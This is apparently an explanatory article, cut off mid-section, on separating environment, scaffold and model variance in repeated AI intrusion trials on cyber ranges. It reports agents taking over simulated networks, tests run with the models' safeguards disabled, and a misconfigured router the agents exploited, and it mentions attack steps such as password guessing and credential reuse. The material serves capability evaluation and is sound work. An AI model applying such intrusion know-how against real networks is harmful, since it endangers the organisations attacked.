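# Separating environment variance from model variance in repeated AI intrusion trials

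## What a repeated intrusion trial measures

A repeated intrusion trial is a test in which an AI agent attacks the same practice network several times, from the same starting point and under the same limits, so that evaluators can estimate how often it succeeds. Government institutes and security companies run these trials to judge what a real attacker could do with the model. Results usually differ between attempts. For example, an agent may take over the whole network in three of ten attempts and stall in the other seven. Part of this variation comes from the model, which can produce different outputs from the same input. Part may come from the software that connects the model to its tools, and part from the network, where a service can crash in one attempt and work normally in another. A result such as "3 of 10" combines the variation from all these sources. The conclusions it supports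 depend on how the evaluators set up the trial and which quantity they meant to estimate.

### Ranges, runs and builds

The practice network is a *cyber range*, an isolated group of machines that people or programs can attack without harming anyone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, often before release, uses several. The one with the longest record is "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network. The attack on it has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to takeover of the whole network. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, an AISI post of April 2026, estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). On both ranges,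 the attacker starts with access to the network, and nobody defends it.

A *run* (also called a "trial" or "attempt") is one agent working once on the range, from a specified starting state until it succeeds, fails or exhausts its budget. The *budget* is usually a limit on tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run on "The Last Ones". A *milestone* is an intermediate step whose completion evaluators can check, such as gaining control of a particular server. A *full-chain success* is a run that completes every required step, from first foothold to final goal.

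Evaluators care about the full chain because a model that can do each step separately may still fail to complete them all together. *CyScenarioBench*, a working draft from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, divides evaluation into single tasks, multi-step paths and whole campaigns. Irregular reports that models commonly do well on isolated tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in sequence or repair errors they caused.

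The model acts on the network through a *scaffold*, software that gives it tools such as a command line, manages its context (the text it can see at one time) and handles retries. Each of these jobs can affect the result. In the main experiment of *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the scaffold replaced the earlier part of a run with a summary whenever the context passed 130,000 tokens. A 100-million-token intrusion needs some method like this, but the agent could fail if a summary omits a password it found hours earlier.

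A *build* is one deployed instance of a range. SpecterOps, the American security company that designed and built ranges for AISI, advertises in *Cyber Ranges for AI* that it can deploy ranges concurrently. Ten runs may therefore use one build that the evaluators reset each time, ten separate builds, or a mixture. The distinction matters because a build's peculiarities affect every run on it. This shared influence is the *build effect*. *Run-level environment noise* is the variation in timing, load and service faults that arises anew in each run. *Model sampling variance* is the spread that arises because the model can answer the same input in different ways.

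### The results so far

Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was the first to complete "The Last Ones". In the April post, AISI reported that the model completed the full chain in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not complete "Cooling Tower", but it got stuck in the sections made of ordinary IT systems, so AISI cautioned that the failure does not necessarily show that the model is weak at attacking industrial equipment.

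A month later the institute had a newer checkpoint of the same model, a later saved state from its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 runs and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. Neither post states how many builds the ten runs used.

AISI published its next range result on 1 December 2026. The range, "Zero Energy", has stronger security controls than "The Last Ones" and no planted route to the goal. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that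 AISI ran the GPT-6.2 Astra trials between 10 and 13 November on a pre-release version.

| Range | Model | Published | Full-chain successes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | AISI |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | AISI |
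| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 completed runs | Mathur |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 | Mathur |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | none | Mathur |

An infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, so evaluators must decide what the success rate measures before they can calculate it. Dropping the run gives 11 of 11, an estimate of the chance of success when the infrastructure works, while counting it as a failure gives 11 of 12, an estimate that includes breakdowns of the range. Dropping the run is sensible for a claim about the model, provided the fault had nothing to do with the agent, and Mathur describes it as unrelated. It would be a poor choice on a range where the agent's attacks bring services down, because evaluators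 would then be discarding runs for something the agent did.

### One success probability

The simplest model of such data gives every run the same probability p of full-chain success and treats the runs as independent. The number of successes c in n runs then follows the binomial distribution:

P(c successes) = C(n, c) · p^c · (1 − p)^(n − c)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The natural estimate of p is c/n, which is 0.3 for the first Mythos Preview checkpoint. Under this model, chance alone produces considerable spread. If p is 0.3 and the network never changes, ten runs yield exactly three successes only 27% of the time and two or fewer 38% of the time. The interval around an observed 3 of 10 is therefore wide.

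The model assumes that p is the same in every run. This assumption fails if the evaluators repair a service halfway through the series or combine runs from two checkpoints. For example, adding April's 3 of 10 to May's 6 of 10 gives 9 of 20, which describes neither checkpoint. The model also assumes that the runs are independent, so that once p is known, the outcome of one run does not help predict the next. An incomplete reset violates this assumption. If an agent locks an administrator's account in run four and the account is still locked in run five, the two outcomes are linked.

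Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, make the same two assumptions explicit for agents in general. In their framework, the success probability p is a property of one task together with one agent configuration (the model, the scaffold, which they call the "harness", and the environment set-up). Outcomes vary randomly across repeated attempts, while p stays fixed. Changing any part of the configuration may change p.

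### Choosing the quantity

The *estimand* is the exact quantity that a set of trials is meant to estimate. A tester with ten runs of "The Last Ones" might want to estimate any of several quantities.

The most direct quantity to measure is p_b, the chance of full-chain success on one fixed build b. Ten independent runs on that build give an estimate of p_b, and further runs make the estimate more precise.

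A second candidate is the average of p_b over a population of builds, which is the probability that the agent succeeds on a build drawn at random. Suppose a deployment flaw leaves half of all builds unsolvable, and the agent succeeds with probability 0.6 on the rest. The average is then 0.3. A tester who makes ten runs on one build will see either about six successes or none, and a hundred more runs on that build will not bring the success rate closer to 0.3. One run on each of ten builds would give about three successes. So two testers with the same agent and the same number of runs can report very different rates and both be right about what they measured.

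Retries lead to another quantity. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits an attacker who can afford to fail. Under the simple model it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the obvious way to estimate it is to insert the observed rate. For 3 successes in 10 runs and k = 5 that gives 1 − 0.7^5 = 0.832. Milletarì and Kundu set out a better estimator, which they credit to earlier work by Chen and colleagues:

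pass@k estimate = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The formula counts groups of recorded runs. Ten runs can form C(10, 5) = 252 groups of five. Seven of the runs failed, so C(7, 5) = 21 of those groups contain only failures. The other 231 include at least one success, so the estimate is 231/252 = 0.917.

The group-counting estimator is right on average, even though it returns 0.917 after three successes in ten runs and the correct answer for p = 0.3 is 0.832. The tester does not know p, and ten runs may produce one success or five instead of three, so the methods should be compared across all the counts that could have occurred. If p is 0.3 and the ten-run trial is repeated many times, the group-counting estimator returns 0.5 after one success, 0.917 after three and 1 after six or more, and its average over all outcomes is 0.832. Inserting the observed rate gives 0.832 after three successes but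 averages only 0.760. It runs low because the curve (1 − p)^k is convex, so a count below expectation raises the estimated chance of total failure by more than an equally large excess lowers it.

The estimator is unbiased only in the sense of this average, so the estimate from a single trial can be far from the true value. With p = 0.3, n = 10 and k = 5, its standard error is about 0.21, so the second and third decimals of 0.917 carry little information. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint failed four times in ten, so every group of five attempts includes at least one success and the pass@5 estimate is exactly 1. This does not mean that five attempts are certain to produce a success. Similarly, an agent with no successes gets an estimate of 0 for every k, but as Milletarì and Kundu point out, this does not show that its true probability of success is zero.

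*pass^k* is the probability that all k attempts succeed. It fits questions of dependability, such as whether a company could rely on the agent to test its network every night, or whether an attacker with a single chance at each of several identical targets would take them all. Under the simple model it equals p^k. Its unbiased estimator, which Yao and colleagues introduced with a benchmark for tool-using agents called τ-bench, again counts groups:

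pass^k estimate = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If three of ten runs succeed, both runs succeed in 3 of the 45 possible pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 is 3/45 = 0.067. Squaring the observed success rate instead gives 0.3² = 0.09, but that method is biased upward.

| Quantity | 3 of 10, unbiased | 3 of 10, rate inserted | 6 of 10, unbiased | 6 of 10, rate inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@2 | 0.533 | 0.510 | 0.867 | 0.840 |
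| pass@5 | 0.917 | 0.832 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| pass^2 | 0.067 | 0.090 | 0.333 | 0.360 |
| pass^5 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.024 | 0.078 |

Three successes in ten runs give a pass@5 of 92% and a pass^2 of 7%. Neither estimator works when k is larger than n, since ten runs contain no group of twenty, so any figure for pass@20 from ten runs depends entirely on the binomial formula. Differences between builds make that formula unreliable, because retries do not help on a build that the agent cannot solve.

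Another problem with pass@k as a measure of danger is that it assumes k fresh attempts, each on a network unaffected by the earlier ones. This holds on a range that evaluators reset between runs, but on a real network a failed first attempt may alert the defenders and make the second harder. The ranges in AISI's April post had no active defenders, and the agent was not penalized for actions that would have triggered a security alert. A pass@5 score on such a range better describes an attacker with five similar, unwarned targets than one with five tries at the same company.

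The mean number of completed steps measures progress when runs rarely or never complete the full chain. It distinguishes Mythos Preview from Opus 4.6 (22 steps against 16) more finely than a count of full chains would. But the mean can hide the distribution of results. If three of ten runs completed all 32 steps and the mean was 22, the other seven averaged about 18, and possibly no run ended near 22. A mean of 22 out of 32 also doesn't correspond to a 69% probability of any outcome, because one hard step can stop most runs at the same place.

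Runs that all succeed can still differ in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs on "Zero Energy". Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in tokens, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. For a defender who hopes to notice an intrusion in time, the threefold difference in duration may matter more than the success rate.

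### Budget, scaffold and elicitation

An agent that stops at 10 million tokens has a different p from the same agent at 100 million. The chart of steps in AISI's April post shows models still making progress as the budget grows, and the institute expected Mythos Preview to keep improving beyond the 100-million limit. A success rate therefore applies to a particular model at a particular budget. The number of runs behind the chart also varies by budget. Claude Opus 4.5 has 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 up to 100 million, so there is less evidence for its result at the larger budget.

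McFadyen and her co-authors, most of whom work at AISI, studied the effect of budget on seven benchmarks, two of them in cybersecurity. They found that newer models usually gained more from large budgets than older ones did, so a comparison at a small fixed budget can understate the newer model's lead. They recommend that evaluators report performance as a function of computing effort and compare models at matched budgets. Their data for "The Last Ones" have 5 runs per model, while AISI's posts give 10 for Mythos Preview, so the two sets of figures should not be treated as one dataset.

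McFadyen and colleagues' work is also relevant to pass@k. Five runs at 100 million tokens each use 500 million tokens, which a tester could instead use for one very long run. They compared these two uses of a fixed total and found that several parallel attempts helped least on tasks with a persistent environment. The comparison covered terminal work, software engineering and mathematics, but excluded the cyber data. The finding may also hold for ranges, where an agent also builds on what it has already gained, but the comparison doesn't establish how large the effect would be there.

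Smaller choices also affect p. In the cyber runs that McFadyen and colleagues used, the agent learned whether it had completed the task but got no signal of partial progress. A tester who announced each milestone, or who gave no feedback at all, would be estimating a different p.

*Elicitation* means getting a model to show what it can do, through better prompts, better tools, longer budgets and a scaffold that suits the task. AISI described its "Zero Energy" results as "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026) and noted that better scaffolding, larger budgets or a human steering the agent could improve them (Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, 2026). Treating a success as a floor is sound, because anyone with the same model can copy the tested set-up and should then do at least as well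 on the same range. A failure under a simple scaffold shows only that the model did not get through with that scaffold and budget, which is all that can be said of GPT-5.6 Sol on "Zero Energy".

AISI tested the models with their safeguards disabled, so the result is a lower bound on the model's capability. It doesn't show what an ordinary customer could get from the public version, which may refuse the request.

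### When the network is noise and when it is the target

When a tester compares how well two models can break into a network, variation in the network is noise. If only one model is given a build with a broken domain controller (the server that manages accounts and passwords on a Windows network), the difference in their success rates partly reflects luck. The tester should give both models the same builds, or spread the builds evenly between them, and keep faults in individual runs as rare as possible.

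Suppose the claim is that a model can take over small corporate networks of a certain kind. These networks differ in layout, patching and configuration, and how the success rate varies between them is part of what the trial needs to measure. A tester who holds the environment fixed removes that variation and gets a precise result for only one network.

Milletarì and Kundu make the same distinction between a fixed benchmark and the wider population of tasks it represents. More attempts can make uncertainty about the benchmark's own tasks arbitrarily small, but uncertainty about untested tasks remains. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the standard error of the mean success rate was 0.025 when they treated all 400 attempts as independent evidence about the population. It was 0.073, nearly three times as large, when they accounted for the grouping by task. The same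 mathematics applies when attempts are grouped by build instead of by task.

In "Zero Energy", for example, a misconfigured router let the agent forge connections that appeared to come from inside the range. The agent could then reach protected internal services and domain controllers directly, without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, according to the passage from AISI's technical report in Help Net Security. The fault affected every run and put both Astra models further inside the network than AISI had intended, so more runs with the same router settings would not average it out. It does limited harm to a comparison of the two models, since both had the same advantage, but it is a serious problem for the claim that they can break into a hardened network from outside. AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation and to test starting positions both outside and inside it,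 according to Mathur.

Fresh copies would not necessarily have helped. If the evaluators deploy ten builds from one template, any error in the template affects all ten and therefore the average. That average also describes only the population from which the builds come. Ten copies of "Zero Energy" could show how much chance differences in deployment matter, but they could not represent ten companies, most of which have cloud services, real users and old systems that the range lacks. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, respected that limit when he wrote that the results are not proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

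Testers may also want to keep some run-level noise. Irregular's scenarios include monitoring tools that respond to the attacker and simulated employees whose wariness varies with their role. If such an employee can fall for a forged message in one run and report it in the next, part of the spread in outcomes comes from the environment by design, because real employees are unpredictable too. A tester would use the same scripted reply in every run to measure how consistently the model behaves, but would let the reply vary and include its effect in p to estimate the chance of success against a staffed company.

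## Where differences between runs come from and how large they are

Two runs can end differently because of the model, the scaffold, the network or the computing service that hosts the model. Researchers have measured variation from each of these, but nearly always on benchmarks for coding and tool use, where a run costs much less than a full intrusion. Those benchmarks show how the variation arises, but the amounts measured on them are at best a rough guide to the amounts on a cyber range.

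### Sampling and temperature

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it calculates a score for every token it could write next. Software then turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the draw favours the top scores. If token i has score z_i and the temperature is T, then

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

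If there are only two candidate tokens, with scores 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance of being picked at temperature 1 and a 97% chance at temperature 0.3. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the highest-scoring token instead, which is called *greedy decoding*.

An agent samples many tokens during a run, and one different token can lead to a different command. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for penetration testing (authorized attacks that probe a system's defences), describes two customers who rescanned unchanged code and got different numbers of findings. The review explains this with a bound. If each of the L decisions in a run has at most probability κ of coming out the same way in two runs, the runs match throughout with probability at most κ^L. With κ = 0.99 and L = 500, that is 0.7%. This bound applies only to identical paths.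 Two runs can use different commands and both take over the domain controller, so outcomes may vary much less than paths do.

### Why temperature 0 still gives different answers

Greedy decoding doesn't give the same text every time, although in theory it should, because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step. The order of additions therefore affects the result. For example, (10^20 + 0.1) − 10^20 gives 0 because rounding loses the 0.1, but (10^20 − 10^20) + 0.1 gives 0.1.

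*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, explains why the order in which numbers are added changes between identical requests. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and its arithmetic routines may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the answer to one request can depend on other people's traffic. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two tokens with almost equal scores ranks first.

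The company gave the model Qwen3-235B the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers agreed for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and 8 with "New York City". When the company used routines that keep the order of addition fixed at any batch size, all 1,000 were identical.

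Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how rounding affects test scores. They ran four open models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of graphics-card type, number of cards and batch size. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which reasons at length before it answers, was tested on problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. In the common 16-bit number format BF16, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. In a 32-bit format, which rounds much less, the standard deviation was zero. The competition has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was 1.04 points.

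Yuan and colleagues say the order of addition changes because of how the graphics card schedules parallel threads. Thinking Machines disputes this, because the same calculation on the same batch gives exactly the same result each time. An evaluator who uses the model through a commercial service controls neither the thread scheduling nor the batch.

### How much coding agents vary

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much coding agents' results vary between runs. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from software projects, in which the agent edits the code and automated tests check the result. They paired three models with two scaffolds, a minimal one they wrote themselves called nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym. They ran each pair at the temperature the model's developers recommend and at temperature 0. Ten passes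 through all 500 tasks in each of the twelve configurations produced 60,000 trajectories (complete records of what an agent wrote and what its tools returned).

The table gives the mean share of tasks solved, with the standard deviation between passes in percentage points.

| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
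| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of the ten passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. Qwen3-32B on R2E-Gym, for example, scored between 21.4% and 26.4% at its recommended temperature. A developer who ran that agent once before a change and once after could easily mistake a 3-point difference due to chance for an improvement, so Bjarnason and colleagues also calculate how many runs a comparison needs.

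Setting the temperature to 0 increased the standard deviation in four of the six pairs and left it unchanged in the other two. A standard deviation from ten passes is uncertain by about a quarter, so these increases don't prove that temperature 0 makes agents less consistent, but nothing here suggests that it makes them more consistent. The setting also affected some agents' performance. DeepSWE-preview's mean on nano-agent fell from 31.4% to 20.4%, while Devstral-2's barely changed. An evaluator who chooses temperature 0 to make range results less variable may therefore measure a weaker agent without reducing the variation.

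Runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their tokens. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median position of the first difference was token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0. Bjarnason and colleagues trace one pair of Qwen3-32B runs that split at token 94. One run wrote "Let me search", then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. The other wrote "Let me check", then searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

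The benchmark score's standard deviation is only 1.5 points because the score is an average over 500 tasks, and averaging removes most of the variation in each one. If tasks vary independently, the variance of the score is the average variance of a single task divided by 500. A standard deviation of 0.015 then implies a single-task variance of 0.015² × 500 = 0.11, or a standard deviation of about 0.34, compared with 0.5 for a fair coin. A range trial, which can swing between total success and failure, is one task, so 0.34 is the more relevant figure.

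That figure also hides large differences between tasks. In groups of five attempts, DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym solved 15.5% of tasks every time, 37.4% some of the time, and 47.1% never. An evaluator cannot tell from coding data which of these kinds of task a given range resembles.

The ten passes repeated everything, including the agents' tool calls, so the figures include both environment noise and model sampling. Bjarnason and colleagues did not separate the two. They expect variation to grow in longer tasks because an early difference has more time to spread. That is plausible, but a long run also gives an agent more chances to recover from a bad start. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on "Zero Energy", evidently by very different paths, since the fastest run took about a third of the median time.

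### The choice of scaffold

Scaffold design can explain why two evaluators report different success rates for the same model, but not why runs within one trial differ, since the scaffold normally stays the same throughout. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the coding tasks with nano-agent and 34.9% with R2E-Gym, a gap far larger than any spread between repeated passes. Part of the gap may come from the limit on tool calls, which was 500 per attempt for nano-agent and 100 for R2E-Gym. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs benchmarks independently, reports that changing the scaffold on the same test made a smaller difference, up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

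*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) compares the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench. Changing only the scaffold moved one model's average reward by as much as 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one scaffold and came last of three models under another. But each combination of model and scaffold was tested on only 15 tasks, with one attempt at each, so 0.267 is a difference of four tasks. If every attempt were a coin flip, the best and worst of four equally good scaffolds would differ by about four tasks on average. Real tasks are usually more predictable than coin flips, so chance would probably produce a smaller gap. Still, Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant effect and judged the noise to be about as large as the spread, so their data are compatible with either a large scaffold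 effect or none.

Their experiment on ComtradeBench, a benchmark of their own, gives clearer evidence. The agent has to download trade records from an unreliable service, remove duplicates and submit the result. When the scaffold handled the retries, duplicates and submission, the submitted data was identical for all seven models, and all scored perfectly. When the models had to do this work themselves, their accuracy ranged from 0 to 1. A cyber-range scaffold that automatically retries failed exploits or keeps a list of stolen passwords could hide differences between models in the same way.

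The same benchmark shows how a result that looks random can depend on one choice. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-4o 30 times on the task of removing duplicates, and it succeeded 14 times. In all 14 successes, and in none of the 16 failures, the model changed a page number that was off by one. An evaluator with only the totals would see a success rate of about one half, but one who read the logs would see that the outcome seems to depend on whether the model makes this change.

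Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, a study led from Stanford University, asked how well agent benchmarks support rankings. Their main dataset has 29,923 attempts on nine benchmarks, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. They used generalizability theory, a statistical method for dividing variation among its sources, and calculated

reliability = V_signal / (V_signal + V_error)

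Here V_signal is the variance from differences the ranking should capture, and V_error is the variance from everything else that could change the order. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the models alone. The lowest value was for Online-Mind2Web, a web navigation test, where lasting differences between models made up only about 15% of the relevant variance. Adding infinitely many similar tasks would raise that reliability only to 0.153, because the main uncertainty is how each model would perform with other scaffolds.

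These figures are much stronger evidence that one complete system beats another than that one model beats another. But they come from only two or three scaffolds per benchmark, and some are very imprecise. For Online-Mind2Web, Hardy and colleagues' measure of how closely scaffolds agree on the ranking of models is 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. Their data also contain few repeated attempts by the same system at the same task, so a model reliability of 0.148 doesn't mean that scaffolds cause 85% of the spread between runs.

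### Chance inside one scaffold

Even a fixed scaffold can add to the spread between runs, because its retry limits, time limits and summaries may turn a small difference into a different outcome. *ARIA* (2026) describes an agent that tests car infotainment systems. Its developers ran each of six test scenarios five times under identical conditions. Within each scenario, all the runs that reached a verdict agreed. Most of the variation came from runs that stopped with an error because the agent had used up its retries or reached its step limit. Similarly, an agent on a range might always find the right route but sometimes run out of retries or steps before finishing.

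The scaffold must also handle faults at the company hosting the model. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, through different companies. Some companies rejected requests because of rate limits, some returned cut-off answers, and a few responses exceeded the ten-minute time limit. Epoch AI retried each question up to three times and counted remaining errors as failures, so these faults lowered the scores.

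Rare faults matter more in a long intrusion than in a short quiz. If one model call in 10,000 failed and the scaffold could not recover, a run of 5,000 calls would end early 39% of the time.

*Context compaction*, which replaces older history in long runs with summaries, also adds randomness. When a model writes the summary, the text can vary like any other model output, so two runs with the same history may keep different facts. Bjarnason and colleagues kept the full history in both of their scaffolds and left compaction to future work, but the runs on "The Last Ones" that McFadyen and colleagues analysed used it. This difference is the strongest reason to doubt that the spread on SWE-bench Verified carries over to a range.

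Scoring can add noise after the agent has finished. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded. Three complete reruns gave standard deviations of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. Having the judge score the same recorded runs three times gave 0.95 and 0.79. These numbers are rough because there were only three repetitions and the model set-ups differed slightly, but judging alone produced variation similar to that of a complete rerun. A range can avoid this noise in measuring full-chain success if the agent has to retrieve a secret file that a program can check. Scores for partial progress can still have this noise if a model reads the logs to decide which milestones the agent reached.

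### The environment

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which an agent solves tasks through a command line inside a container, an isolated software environment with its own share of memory and processor time. The benchmark recommends a share for each task. Anthropic ran the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks under six resource configurations, from strict enforcement of the recommendation to no upper limit.

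Under strict enforcement, the system killed a container as soon as it exceeded its resource allocation, and infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of tasks. The error rate fell to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and to 0.5% with no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement. Raising resources to three times the recommendation mainly made the benchmark more stable. It did not significantly change the success rate (p = 0.40), because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Increases beyond that point also made the benchmark easier, because the additional memory let agents install large packages and run heavy tests that the tighter limits had ruled out. Errors fell by a further 1.6 points, while success rose by almost 4.

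The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. These differences between settings correspond to differences between builds on a range. A brief memory peak that ends one run but not the next would be run-level environment noise. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because the model service responds more slowly when it is busy. It did not measure this effect, but recommends running tests at several times and on several days to average it out.

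Epoch AI judges that the environment usually matters less than the scaffold unless it is broken or the agent can exploit it to cheat. That judgement comes from benchmarks in which each agent works in its own small container. A range has many machines that depend on one another, and the agent is trying to break into them. Several kinds of variation can follow:

- **Service start order.** If a file server starts before the domain controller is ready, it may reject every login, and a route through that server does not exist in that run.
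- **Timeouts.** A password-guessing attack might take four minutes on an idle machine and six on a busy one. With a five-minute limit on commands, the same attack works in one run and fails in the next.
- **Lockouts.** If an account locks after five wrong passwords, an agent that happens to try the right one fourth gets in. An agent that tries the same passwords in a less fortunate order loses the account.
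- **Damage done by the agent.** An exploit can crash the service it attacks and close the only route to the goal for the rest of the run.

None of the benchmark studies measured how often such events decide whether an intrusion succeeds. *ContractBench* (2026) gives indirect evidence about timeouts and lockouts. It tests whether agents respect conditions such as the expiry time of a download link. The study used a simulated clock, fixed every random element of the environment and ran the models at temperature 0. Results still varied between runs, mostly on eight tasks, while the other 25 gave almost the same result each time. The variation was concentrated in tasks with short expiry times or strict rate limits, where a slightly different order of actions decided whether the agent finished in time.

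The environment in *ContractBench* added no randomness, but its rules determined how much the model's randomness mattered. This makes it difficult to assign each source a fixed share of the differences between runs. Suppose a service starts late in half of all runs and the agent, independently, checks it a second time in half of all runs. A run fails only when the service is late and the agent doesn't check again, so 75% of runs succeed. Every run would succeed if the evaluator repaired the service or if the agent always checked twice. Since either change removes all of the spread, it would be wrong to credit the whole spread to whichever source the evaluator fixed first. An analysis of variance assigns a third to the service, a third to the agent and a third to the interaction between them.

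### Repeated attacks on one target

Published results from ranges with many machines, such as AISI's, report the number of successes but don't separate the variation between runs by source. The closest direct measurement comes from *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026), which used a much simpler target. Four models each attacked a single machine 100 times, with at most 25 steps per run. The machine ran three deliberately vulnerable services: a web shop, a remote login with a weak password, and a file server open to anyone. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite exploited all three services in 85 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and qwen2.5-coder:14b in 25.

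The models failed for different reasons. Qwen declared the attack finished too early in 52 runs, and GPT-4o-mini reached the step limit in 23. An overload at Anthropic cut short 39 of Claude's runs because the scaffold did not retry failed requests, and the other 61 all succeeded. All of Claude's failures therefore coincided with a fault in the hosting service, so its raw success rate of 61% is a poor estimate of how often it would succeed when the service works. An earlier draft of the study counted these errors as refusals by the model, and it took a full check of the logs to correct this.

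Erdem's data also support the distinction between paths and outcomes. At temperature 0.3, GPT-4o-mini used 98 different strategies in 100 runs, Qwen used 69, and Gemini used 48. Qwen succeeded least often, so success rates did not consistently rise or fall with the number of strategies. The count for Claude is not comparable because a missing scaffold setting left the model at temperature 1.0.

Reusing passwords across services matters particularly for longer intrusions. Qwen tried passwords from the file server on the remote login in 57% of runs and GPT-4o-mini in 49%, while Claude and Gemini never did. Qwen had access to its full history, whereas the scaffold gave the other three only their initial instructions and the last ten messages. Loss of history might explain the result for Claude and Gemini, but GPT-4o-mini reused passwords under the same restriction. Separating the model's effect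 from the scaffold's would require a test that gives all four models the same access to their history.

The first successful exploit in these short attacks typically came within 15 to 30 seconds, so faults and summaries had little time to accumulate as they would in a run lasting hours. The scaffold also prompted the agent to move on when it repeated itself or stayed in one phase too long, which probably made the runs more alike. Erdem deployed a fresh copy of the target for each batch of runs, so all runs in a batch shared one build. The success rates don't show how much the results would change on another build.

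## What repeated runs can reveal about the environment's share

An evaluator can estimate how much success depends on the build by making several runs on each of several builds. If success rates differ more between builds than chance would produce, the builds differ in difficulty. The evaluator can't learn this from many runs on a single build or from one run on each of many builds.

### Splitting the variance

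Suppose an evaluator draws a build at random and makes one run on it. Let Y be 1 if the run achieves full-chain success and 0 if it doesn't, and let p_b be the agent's success probability on build b. The *law of total variance* divides the variance of Y into two parts:

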